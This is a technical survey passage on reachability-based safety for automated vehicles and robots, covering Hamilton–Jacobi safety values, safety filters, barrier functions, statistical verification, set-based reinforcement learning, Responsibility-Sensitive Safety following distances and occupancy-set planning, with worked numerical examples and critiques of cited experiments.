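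For the obstacle task, Leurent's thesis measures a related loss, the difference at each step between the discounted return the planner could have had by acting optimally with known dynamics and the return it went on to collect. The robust planner's average loss shrank roughly as a power of the number of samples. The nominal planner lost less on average but more in its worst episodes. This loss combines the effects of the worst-case objective's conservatism, the looseness of the boxes and the limits of the tree search, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

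The oracle's results limit how much return tighter boxes could recover. If an exact robust planner can't beat the oracle on average, removing the approximation gap would raise the interval planner's mean return by at most 0.11 at the roundabout with known routes, 0.3 at the intersection and 1.2 among the obstacles. The 0.3 at the intersection is about what a car loses by driving below full speed for little more than half a decision per episode, if the table's returns are undiscounted. The gap itself could still be much larger if it is similar for every plan.

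The papers also don't report how often the selected plan's boxes were free of collisions. A high surrogate value doesn't guarantee that they were, so we can't tell how many of the 100 safe crossings had a certificate.

### The confidence level

The 2020 appendix uses the unusual setting δ = 0.9, which read literally means only 10% confidence, but this matters less in practice than that figure suggests. In the friction example with 100 samples, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces β_N from 5.7 to 5.2, which shrinks the region by only about 10%. With normally distributed noise, a region of that size would still almost always contain the true parameters at any one time, because the theorem's bound is very conservative.

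The error in the printed formula for the cube around the region matters much more. If the experiments used that formula, the robust planner relied on boxes that often had no valid guarantee to avoid collisions. The published code should settle both questions.

### Drivers who match the model

In all the traffic experiments, the simulated drivers accelerate and steer by the same kind of rule that the planner assumes. At the roundabout, the simulator draws their parameters from the planner's own ambiguity set, so the true model is always in Θ. The main mismatch is that the simulated cars follow nonlinear equations of motion, while the improved predictor uses linear ones.

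There is no such match with real drivers, and Leurent himself doubts that linear dynamics can describe human behaviour accurately. He adds that no safety analysis protects against events outside the model, such as a tree falling onto the road.

A harder test in highway-env could use traffic that follows the intelligent driver model while the planner still predicts it with the linear law. In the example above, the intelligent driver model gives braking of 0.7 metres per second squared at a gap of 60 metres and 5.3 at a gap of 30. The linear law with the earlier parameters, θ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), gives 1.5 and 1.7 at the same gaps. Wider parameter ranges could cover both kinds of driver, but the boxes would also grow, and the car might no longer find a gap to enter.

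## Using reachability while training a policy

The interval planner computes reachable sets for each plan while the car drives. Reachability can also be part of training, either to learn which states are still safe or to make a policy easier to verify afterwards.

### A game over the smallest margin

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* treats safety as a game between a controller and a disturbance. The designer picks a *safety margin* g(x) that is negative exactly when the state x counts as a failure. The controller tries to keep the margin high, and the disturbance tries to lower it. The score is the smallest margin ever reached, instead of a sum of rewards. The *safety value* M(x) is the score the controller can guarantee from state x, and in discrete time it satisfies the *Isaacs equation*:

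M(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of M(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The states with M ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the controller can avoid failure forever, even under the worst disturbance.

The disturbance reacts to the controller's choice and can change at every step, so if the real unknown is a fixed parameter, M is a lower bound on the margin the controller can guarantee. A rectangular set gives a lower bound on return for the same reason.

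Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the margin is its distance to the wall, negative for positions beyond it. Braking reduces the car's speed by between 5 and 8 metres per second each second, depending on the disturbance. In the worst case, the reduction is 5, and the car travels 10 metres before it stops. From 15 metres away, M is 5. From 8 metres away, M is −2, so the controller can't guarantee that the car will avoid the wall.

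### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Repeated updates solve the robust Bellman equation from any starting guess, but they can fail for the Isaacs equation. For a car that stays parked 5 metres from the wall, the Isaacs equation becomes M = min{5, M}. Every number up to 5 is a solution, so updates that start at −3 stay at −3. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) notes that such updates need a specific starting guess to reach the correct solution.

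As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Jaime Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor in 2019 so that reinforcement learning could use the equation:

M(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of M(f(x, u, d)) }.

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the updates converge to the solution from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

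For the car that starts braking 8 metres from the wall, the margins are 8, 0.5 and −2. With γ = 0.9, working backwards gives a value of −2 at the end, 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.75 one second earlier, and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−1.75) ≈ −0.78 at the start. With γ = 0.99, the starting value is −1.88, close to the true −2. With γ = 0.8, it is +0.4, which makes a car that may be about to crash look safe.

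The discounted value is never below the true one, because discounting averages the Isaacs minimum with the current margin, which is never smaller than that minimum. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1, but convergence slows. Reducing the error of the starting guess to 1% of its initial size takes at most 21 updates with γ = 0.8 and at most 459 with γ = 0.99.

Another option is to discount the margins themselves and take the smallest γᵗg(x_t). Multiplying by γᵗ can't change a margin's sign, so the car at 8 metres gets a negative value (−1.28) even with γ = 0.8. But every safe state then has a value of 0, so the value no longer shows how close a safe car is to failure. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reviews discounted formulations that keep the exact meaning of reachability and derives a Bellman operator for one of them.

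### Safety filters

The safety value shows whether a car can avoid failure but not how well it does its task. A car that stays parked 100 metres from the wall makes no progress but has a value of 100, equal to its margin. A controller that only maximised M would get no reward for crossing the junction.

A safety filter combines the two objectives. A *task policy*, trained for reward, proposes an action u. If M is at least 0 at every next state the disturbance could cause, the filter allows u. Otherwise it substitutes the *fallback action*, which has the highest worst-case value. A filter that intervenes only when necessary is called *least restrictive*.

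Suppose the task policy's action would keep the car at 10 metres per second for another second. If the car starts 25 metres away, it would end up 15 metres away with M = 5, so the filter allows the action. If it starts 15 metres away, it would end up 5 metres away with M = −5, so the filter brakes. The filter switches between allowing the action and braking at a starting distance of 20 metres.

The set with M ≥ 0 could also help the interval planner, whose plans can end with the car moving too fast to stop. If the last box of a plan lies entirely inside this set, the fallback can keep the car safe after the plan ends.

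### When a filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding a policy's actions during training with a perfect filter does not lower the return that learning can eventually reach, though engineers often assume that overriding actions hampers learning and lowers this return. A *perfect filter* always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if every next state it can lead to lies in the largest safe set.

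The theorem compares two problems. In one, the policy must maximise expected return and never fail, with probability 1. In the other, the filter is part of the environment and the policy can propose anything. For the filtered problem, the theorem has three conclusions:

- The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with discounting and bounded rewards also converges here.
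- A policy within ε of the best filtered return is within ε of the best safe return when it runs through the same filter.

The maximum return is the same in both problems. A policy that runs through the filter takes only safe actions, so it can't earn a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter also never changes the best safe policy's actions, so that policy earns the same return with or without the filter.

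The proof requires every episode to start in the safe set, which must be closed and not empty. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, rewards must be bounded, and some technical measurability conditions must hold. The most demanding condition is that a perfect filter must exist. If the filter for the braking car assumed a braking strength of only 2.5, it would start braking 30 metres from the wall instead of 20, and no amount of training could recover the lost time.

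The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best policy that never fails, so the filter does not recover any return lost by ruling out failure. The theorem also concerns average return under one transition model, not the worst-case return V^r, and only its safety part covers every possible outcome. To protect against an ambiguity set, the filter has to account for every next state that any model in the set could produce.

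The more common approach, *constrained reinforcement learning*, limits the expected cost of failures. A budget of 0.01 crashes per episode allows an average of ten crashes in a thousand episodes.

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on a simulated three-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The benchmark has more than 40 observation variables, so the team trained neural networks for the safety value and the fallback. They used these in two filters:

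- The value-based filter checks the learned safety value.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepts the action only if the car comes safely to a stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered soft actor-critic or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard constrained method. Both filtered policies ended with returns at least as high as the baselines'. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher return than every other method, probably because the filter kept the car from wasting training time on collisions with the wall.

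These results support the claim about safe training more directly than the claim about optimal return. Neither filter is perfect. The rollout-based filter rejects safe actions whenever its learned fallback can't recover from them, and its guarantee depends on the simulator matching the real car. If the braking strength were uncertain, the filter would need an enclosure of all possible rollouts instead of a single simulated one.

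### From a grid to a neural network

A program can solve the Isaacs equation on a grid when there are only a few state variables. The limit is about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues. A 2026 study of a small robot car used a grid of 5.1 million points for three variables, and six variables at the same resolution would need about 26 trillion points. A junction with two cars exceeds the six-dimension limit if each car has four variables, because the total is eight.

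Neural networks make larger problems feasible, but the learned value is no longer a bound. Several errors affect it:

| Source of error | Effect on the learned safety value |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor below 1 | Too high |
| Learned disturbance misses the worst case | Too high |
| Learned controller misses the best escape | Too low |
| Network fits the training targets imperfectly | Either |

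The filter intervenes early if the value is too low, and can let the car continue into a state where a crash is unavoidable if the value is too high.

### Acting one step earlier

A safety filter can fail even with an accurate grid value if it acts too late. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) studies filters that switch exactly at the boundary of the unsafe set. These filters work if the controller can react instantly, but a real robot updates its commands at intervals and may cross the boundary between updates.

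His remedy is to enlarge the unsafe set to include every state from which the robot could enter the original set within one interval Δt. The computation assumes the disturbance and the task policy both push the robot towards the original set, since the filter doesn't control the robot until the next update. A standard solver can compute the enlarged set, starting from the original safety value.

The test used a simulated car that moves at 0.3 metres per second among four round obstacles. Its task policy ignored the obstacles, so only the filter could steer the car around them.

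| Time between updates | Safe runs out of 100, original set | Safe runs out of 100, enlarged set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The paper includes a proof that the enlarged set guarantees safety, yet 14 to 33 of the 100 runs failed. The proof assumes that the fallback can always keep the car out of the original unsafe set. That is true if the fallback can adjust the steering continuously, but in the test it had to hold each command for a full interval. Borquez acknowledges this mismatch and concludes that the method provides no guarantee in practice.

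The grid may also have contributed to the failures, because in failed runs with the enlarged set the car typically went 6 to 16 millimetres too far, less than the grid's 2-centimetre spacing. The 0.1-second filter had the most failures, whereas shorter intervals should have done better if the update interval were the only problem. Longer intervals enlarge the set more, which also compensates for other errors.

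### Barrier functions from adversarial learning

A least-restrictive filter waits until the last safe moment, so a small error in the learned value can be fatal. A *control barrier function* makes the filter intervene gradually, by limiting how quickly the safety value may fall. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the constraint

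min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(M(x)), where Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), M(f(x, u, d)) }.

The function β is increasing, with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. If β(r) = 0.8r, for example, a value of 10 may not fall below 8 in one step. The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal among those that satisfy the constraint.

The exact safety value is provably a valid barrier function on the entire largest safe set. The fallback action keeps the worst-case Q at M(x), which is at least β(M(x)), so at least one action always satisfies the constraint. Many hand-designed barrier functions certify only part of that set. With a learned Q, the filter can also check an action without equations for the dynamics.

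Training involves a network for Q, a controller and a disturbance. The disturbance learns faster than the controller so that it stays close to the worst response. Because the filter may choose actions that the trained controller never would, the team then trains another disturbance network against many different controllers. At run time, this second disturbance network supplies d, so the filter doesn't have to search for the worst disturbance.

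This shortcut can only overestimate the worst-case Q, since a learned disturbance can't do more damage than the worst one. The paper's robustness result for the learned filter is local. If no small change to the disturbance network would lower Q, the constraint also holds against nearby disturbance policies, but a very different disturbance could still violate it.

On an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set nearly matched the largest one, which the team computed on a grid, and was much bigger than the sets from two hand-designed functions. The team computed the worst disturbance for each finished filter, and all 20 test runs per filter stayed safe.

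The harder test was a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. A disturbance could push any point on its torso with up to 50 newtons of force, and a run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Across 50 runs, the robot stayed safe 100% of the time with the barrier filter, 38% with the least-restrictive filter and 16% with no filter. The least-restrictive filter also switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress.

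The comparison favours the barrier filter because the test disturbances came from the same network that the filter used to predict them. A new adversary trained against the finished filter would be a better test, closer to the one for the pendulum. Even against the original network, 50 safe runs give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

### Values that depend on the conditions

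A safety value computed for dry asphalt may be wrong on a wet road. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) train one network that takes as inputs the shape of the track ahead, the friction coefficient and the strength of the disturbance. The car has eight state variables, and the margin is the distance from its centre of gravity to the nearest track edge.

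The method holds conditions fixed throughout each simulated future, so it is less pessimistic than letting friction change at every step. But the filter must then be given the friction. The experiments varied the true and assumed friction separately, with 30 simulated runs for each pair of values.

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
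| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Errors of up to about 0.10 in the assumed friction caused no failures. With larger errors, assuming too little friction was also dangerous, because the resulting corrections did not suit a car with more grip. The worst friction value therefore depends on what the controller does, so planning for the most slippery road in the ambiguity set is not the same as planning for the worst case.

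For uncertain friction, Sahin and colleagues also tried taking the lowest safety value over a band of ±10%. This is similar to planning for each model separately and then taking the lower value. The minimum can be too high even when the safety values are exact, because each friction value may require a different escape manoeuvre. On 11 tracks not used to train the network, the band reduced the average speed from 13.07 to 12.66 metres per second at a true friction of 0.92, and from 8.93 to 8.21 at 0.6. No run left the track with or without the band. The band was centred on the true friction, so these runs show how much the extra caution reduces speed but not whether it prevents accidents.

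One network covering many conditions was nearly as fast as networks trained specifically for the test track, which were at most 0.09 metres per second faster at any friction level. A network trained only for a friction of 0.92 left the track in every run when friction was 0.6.

The team also tested the filter on a full-size electric car on a dry test track. A professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor at speeds of up to 20.8 metres per second, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, including those where the assumed friction was between 0.80 and 1.00 and the measured value was 0.92. The track test did not include the larger errors that caused failures in simulation, and the team calls the learned safe set uncertified.

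### Statistical checks on a learned value

Testing can give a statistical guarantee for a learned value. The simplest test uses the scenario approach and runs the finished controller from random starting states where the learned value is at least 0. If no run fails, the number of runs gives an upper bound, with high confidence, on the probability that another such run would fail.

*Conformal prediction* instead estimates how much to subtract from the learned value. For each test run, the program records by how much the learned value exceeded the smallest margin in the run. It sorts these n errors and takes number k in the list, counting from the smallest:

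k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres. For a new run drawn in the same way, the actual smallest margin is then at least the learned value minus 1.2 metres with probability at least 95%, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter can therefore intervene when the learned value drops below 1.2 metres instead of 0. At α = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 runs.

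The 95% is an average over both the test runs and the new run, so an unlucky set of test runs can give a correction that is too small. The guarantee also applies only to states and disturbances drawn the same way as in the tests. A filter tends to hold a car near the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most and may also be largest. If the test runs used a learned disturbance, a stronger one could do more damage. A correction found this way is therefore not a worst-case bound, even if α is very small.

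*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to robot arms whose camera may have shifted. Each test unit combines a starting situation with one random camera position, and its score is the largest change that position causes in the robot's commands over the unit's states. The guarantee covers a new camera position drawn from the same distribution, but not the worst position in the allowed range.

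### Training with whole sets

Wendl and colleagues aim for a verified lower bound on return that covers every allowed disturbance, and they train the policy to make this bound easier to compute. The disturbances are observation errors of up to ε in each variable, and they can change at every step.

Set-based training extends an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their return. Standard training passes one observed state at a time through the actor. Set-based training instead passes a zonotope that contains every observation within ε of the state, and gets a zonotope that contains every action the actor might take in response.

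A network's linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, but its activation functions can require an approximation. The ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input ranges from −1 to 3, the method approximates the function by a straight line of slope 0.75 and adds an error term. This gives an output range of −0.75 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 3. If the input is entirely positive or entirely negative, the result is exact. A smaller set is less likely to produce an input range that crosses zero, so its output is easier to enclose tightly.

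The training loss therefore penalises the size of the sets. For the critic, it is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(diameter),

where c is the centre of the output set, y is the usual training target and η is a weight. The actor moves the centre of its action set towards higher estimated returns while shrinking the set. It can shrink the set of actions alone, or also the set of returns that the critic assigns to them.

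This loss does not bound the worst-case return. The logarithm falls without limit as the diameter approaches zero, so the penalty is always lower for an actor that reacts less to its observations, and only the estimated return offsets this. The guarantee is computed after training, when a reachability tool encloses the trained policy's behaviour and finds the lowest possible sum of rewards.

The experiments covered an inverted pendulum, two quadrotor tasks and a navigation task with an obstacle. The set-based agents could be verified for observation errors up to nine times larger than the other agents could. Their verified return also fell more slowly as the errors grew. On the one-dimensional quadrotor, these agents remained robust to errors larger than the 0.1 used in training.

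Agents trained against adversarial observations did well against the attack they had trained on, but their verified returns were no better than after standard training. A low verified return can come from a poor policy or a loose enclosure, so this does not prove that those agents are fragile. Set-based training both improves the policy and tightens the enclosure. The one-legged Hopper robot is too complex for current verification tools, so the comparison there used the lowest returns found under random errors and under a stronger attack. The set-based agent did better under both, which suggests that the benefit is not just tighter enclosures.

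Verification also became faster. For the navigation task, the team tried four tools:

| Tool | Standard agent | Set-based agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 4 s |
| NNV | Could not verify | 1,903 s |

Using reachability during training makes the policy more cautious and training slower. The version that shrinks only the action set had the best verified returns for large errors but worse ones for small errors, and its quadrotor flew to its target more slowly. This version took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as the standard method on three of the small tasks, and nearly eight times as long on Hopper. Using sets in the critic as well took about five times as long as standard training on the navigation task.

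### Wrong observations and wrong dynamics

In 2024, Wendl and colleagues described their agents as "observation-robust", which does not imply that they are robust to wrong dynamics. In their experiments, the equations of motion are known and only the observations are uncertain. With an ambiguity set Θ, the policy may observe the state perfectly but not know how the system will respond.

The two can call for opposite changes to a policy. Suppose a controller tries to keep a position x at 0. At each step it observes x with an error of at most ε and moves by −k times the observed value, with k between 0 and 1. An unmodelled push of at most D then changes the position. In the long run, the largest possible distance from 0 is

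ε + D/k.

The range of actions caused by observation errors has a width of 2kε, so a penalty on that range favours a small k. With ε = 0.1 and no push, the long-run error is at most 0.1 for any k, and a smaller k only makes the controller slower to reach that level. If D is 0.05, however, reducing k from 1 to 0.25 doubles the largest long-run error from 0.15 to 0.30, because a controller that reacts less to observations also corrects less for the push.

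A reachability tool can include both kinds of uncertainty in verification, as long as the model contains bounds on each. Wendl and colleagues warn that their guarantees generally don't carry over to a real system that differs from the model. They point to *reachset-conformant identification*, a way to find a model whose reachable sets contain all the measurements from the real system. The system's future behaviour may still fall outside those sets.

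## How conservative reachable-set methods are in traffic

A car can avoid driving into anyone by staying parked, so a collision-free record means little unless we also know how much the caution reduced driving performance. There are at least five ways to measure that reduction.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe actions rejected | Actions that are safe under every model in Θ but that the method forbids | It requires the exact safe set, which is rarely computable |
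| Interventions per kilometre | How often a filter overrides the driver or policy | A reckless driver triggers more of them |
| Time or speed lost | The difference from the same car with a looser check or none | Averages often leave out runs that ended in a crash |
| Manoeuvres never attempted | Overtakes, merges and turns that the car passes up | It also depends on what the car is trying to achieve |
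| Problems without a solution | Situations in which the planner finds no certified plan | Some of these situations really are dangerous |

Only the first measure isolates the error of approximating the worst case, because the others also include the conservatism of an exact worst-case planner. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses the scenario approach with a finite number of samples to bound, with high probability, how restrictive a filter is.

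Intervention counts are hard to interpret. On tracks that were not used for training, the ordinary filter of Sahin and colleagues changed 74.2% of commands. The version that allowed for a ±10% error in friction changed 72.3%, although it made the car slower. The rate was higher in their track test, but the driver in that test was trying to leave the corridor. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tests another learned filter on a full-size car. That filter seldom intervened on the straights. It intervened at turns and near the track edges, where it cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton metres.

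*Winning a Won Game* (2026) counts overtakes as well as collisions, in 1,000 simulated races per filter with one-tenth-scale cars.

| What the filter learned to do | Safe races | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Avoid collisions and get ahead | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
| Avoid collisions, get ahead and stay ahead | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

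The first filter tended to leave the car stuck behind a slower opponent but was not measurably safer than the third. The second was both less safe and slower, so safety and speed don't always trade off. But the filters have different objectives, so this comparison doesn't show how much loose reachable sets reduce performance.

### When the predicted sets fill the road

In the extreme case, a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the *freezing robot problem*.

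Suppose two pedestrians walk towards a robot with 3 metres between them. If each might drift sideways at up to 0.5 metres per second, the width guaranteed to stay free shrinks by 1 metre every second. After 2.4 seconds it is too narrow for a robot 0.6 metres wide. A robot that needs 3 seconds to reach the gap therefore has no certified path through it, even though two pedestrians would rarely both move into the gap.

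Better predictions would solve the problem in this example, but Trautman and Krause argue that prediction quality has little to do with freezing in general. In a dense crowd, people may stand only half a metre apart, so the robot would find no opening even if it predicted perfectly where each person would go without it there. People get through such crowds because others make room for them.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a later paper, argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation. Its *interacting Gaussian processes* are a joint probability distribution over the paths of the people and the robot, which captures how they avoid each other. Adding models of cooperative people to an ambiguity set would not help a worst-case planner, because the worst case would still be people who don't make room. The designer has to remove the models of those people from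 the set.

### A following distance with no numerical error

Caution can come entirely from the assumptions, as in a rule for following another car. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They argue that a driver who planned for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave, which RSS expresses as numbers.

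For two cars in one lane, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, at a_f. The rear car keeps accelerating at up to a_acc during its response time ρ and then brakes at only a_r. The distance it needs is

d = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

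If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second and a_acc = 2, a_r = 4 and a_f = 8 metres per second squared, then d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives the distances below.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 instead of 4 | 26.25 m |
| Response takes 0.5 seconds instead of 1 | 40.4 m |
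| Rear car does not accelerate while it responds | 45 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 at most | 48.2 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Each distance is the exact worst case under its assumptions, so the approximation gap is zero and better numerical methods would not shorten it. The distances still have a large effect on traffic. If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the required distance, a lane carries about 1,170 cars per hour when that distance is 56.5 metres and about 2,300 when it is 26.25 metres. In the last row, a driver has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which is the case Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn about.

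They want regulators to set the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) suggests drawing them from traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications, and warns that the responses RSS prescribes can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the car. Any network delay would then add to the response time, and in the example each extra tenth of a second adds 3.3 metres to the required distance.

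Under RSS, the car works out the limit on its acceleration for each other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one, which avoids the computation needed to predict all vehicles jointly. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car may not accelerate beyond a_acc during the response time and must then brake at a_r or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than a_f and never reverses.

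The distance formula can also give a distance that is too short. Its proof assumes that a_r is smaller than a_f. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives 1.25 metres, but the rear car needs 7.5. The cars are closest after 2.5 seconds, when their speeds match, but the formula only compares their stopping positions. Since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher a_r for robotic cars, designers should check that it is still smaller than a_f.

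Considering only braking also makes a method more conservative at high speed, where swerving can take less distance. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* compares the distances a car needs to swerve and to brake. As a rough example, a car at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, but only about 35 metres to move 3 metres sideways with the same acceleration. At 10 metres per second, braking takes 12.5 metres and swerving about 17. A fast car with a free lane beside it can therefore be safe at a distance that a braking rule forbids.

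### Everything a lawful driver could do

On roads with several lanes and junctions, no single formula covers everything that other drivers might do. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich computes an *occupancy set* for each road user, which encloses all the places its body could be during a short time interval. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, combine three restrictions:

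- The vehicle's acceleration stays below a physical limit.
- The vehicle keeps to permitted lanes, does not reverse, has limited engine power and drives at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit.
- Certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the controlled car.

The final set contains only places that all three restrictions allow. A driver who meets the restrictions can't leave it, so it encloses all lawful behaviour.

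The size of the set also depends on how a program applies traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) considers a road with a no-passing sign. The simple approach computes everywhere another car could go and then removes the illegal regions. This can leave places the car could reach only by first driving through an illegal region. The paper's method removes more of the set while keeping every legal behaviour, which gives the automated car more room to find a safe path.

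The planner checks each new plan against these sets before the car follows it. A plan passes only if it comes with a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. If no new plan passes, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the last plan that did. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the same requirement in a larger decision system, where each driving behaviour must supply both a normal and a fail-safe trajectory.

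*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler emergency manoeuvre makes the planner more cautious. A car at 20 metres per second stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in 5 seconds if it brakes at 4. If another car may speed up or slow down by up to 4 metres per second squared, its possible positions spread by 12.5 metres in either direction over 2.5 seconds and by 50 metres over 5 seconds. The paper's evaluation uses emergency braking at 4 metres per second squared to balance comfort against excess caution.

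Limited sensor range can also force a car to slow down. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments*, precompute a reachable set from a simple vehicle model plus a bound on how far the real car can deviate from it. For static obstacles, they prove that a safe trajectory always remains available if

planning time + stopping time ≤ T, and T + planning time ≤ sensing time,

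where T is the length of each planned trajectory and the car starts with a safe one. With half a second of planning and 5 seconds to stop, the sensing time must be 6 seconds, or 120 metres at 20 metres per second. This condition is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be, because it converts the stopping time to distance at full speed. A braking car covers only 50 metres in those 5 seconds, so about 70 metres of sensing range would be enough in this example.

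Wang and Althoff tested their method on 2,816 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In each one, they replaced a recorded car with their own. A safety layer changes the actions that reinforcement learning proposes as little as possible so that the resulting trajectory passes the check. In a first test, the proposed actions were random:

| How the scenario ended | Share |
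| --- | --- |
| No certified speed profile at the start | 16.5% |
| No certified lateral motion at the start | 1.1% |
| Another vehicle caused a collision | 11.5% |
| Reached the goal | 23.8% |
| Ran out of time | 47.1% |

In about one in six scenarios, a human driver was in a situation from which the planner found no certified speed profile. Some of these failures may be justified, since some drivers follow so closely that they would crash if the car ahead braked hard. Others come from approximation. To make the optimisation fast, Wang and Althoff replace the safe set for the end of the plan with a simpler shape that keeps about 92% of its area on average. They also leave out escapes by swerving, because the set of states from which swerving works is on average smaller than the set from which braking works. But the two sets may overlap only partly, so comparing their sizes doesn't show how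 much including swerving would help.

Wang and Althoff then removed the scenarios without a certified speed profile, which left 2,352 for training and testing. The agent with the safety layer never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than the one without it. Because of the filtering, their conclusion that safety doesn't impair performance applies only to situations where a certified plan exists at the start. The safety layer took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between the car's replans. They expect it to run faster without the Python interfaces.

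### What the sets and the traffic rules cost

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) measured safety and lost distance in the same runs. In its system, the large language model GPT-4o proposes three driving actions in order of preference. The system checks them in that order with reachability analysis and uses the first that passes. If none passes, the car brakes hard.

The tests ran in highway-env, the simulator Leurent had used to test the interval method. The three traffic settings, in the order the table lists them, were four lanes with lighter traffic, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with denser traffic. Each setting had 30 runs of up to 6 seconds. One version of the check assumed that other cars would keep their current velocity, its "most likely" prediction, and another used occupancy sets. Both versions ran with and without three German traffic rules for the controlled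 car, covering safe distance, unnecessary hard braking and the speed limit.

| Prediction | Traffic rules | Runs without a collision | Distance (m) | Steps spent in emergency braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | No | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114.4, 93.7, 98.7 | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% |
| Most likely | Yes | 100%, 97%, 100% | 84.4, 68.4, 72.5 | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% |
| Occupancy sets | No | 100%, 100%, 100% | 113.6, 88.6, 86.4 | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% |
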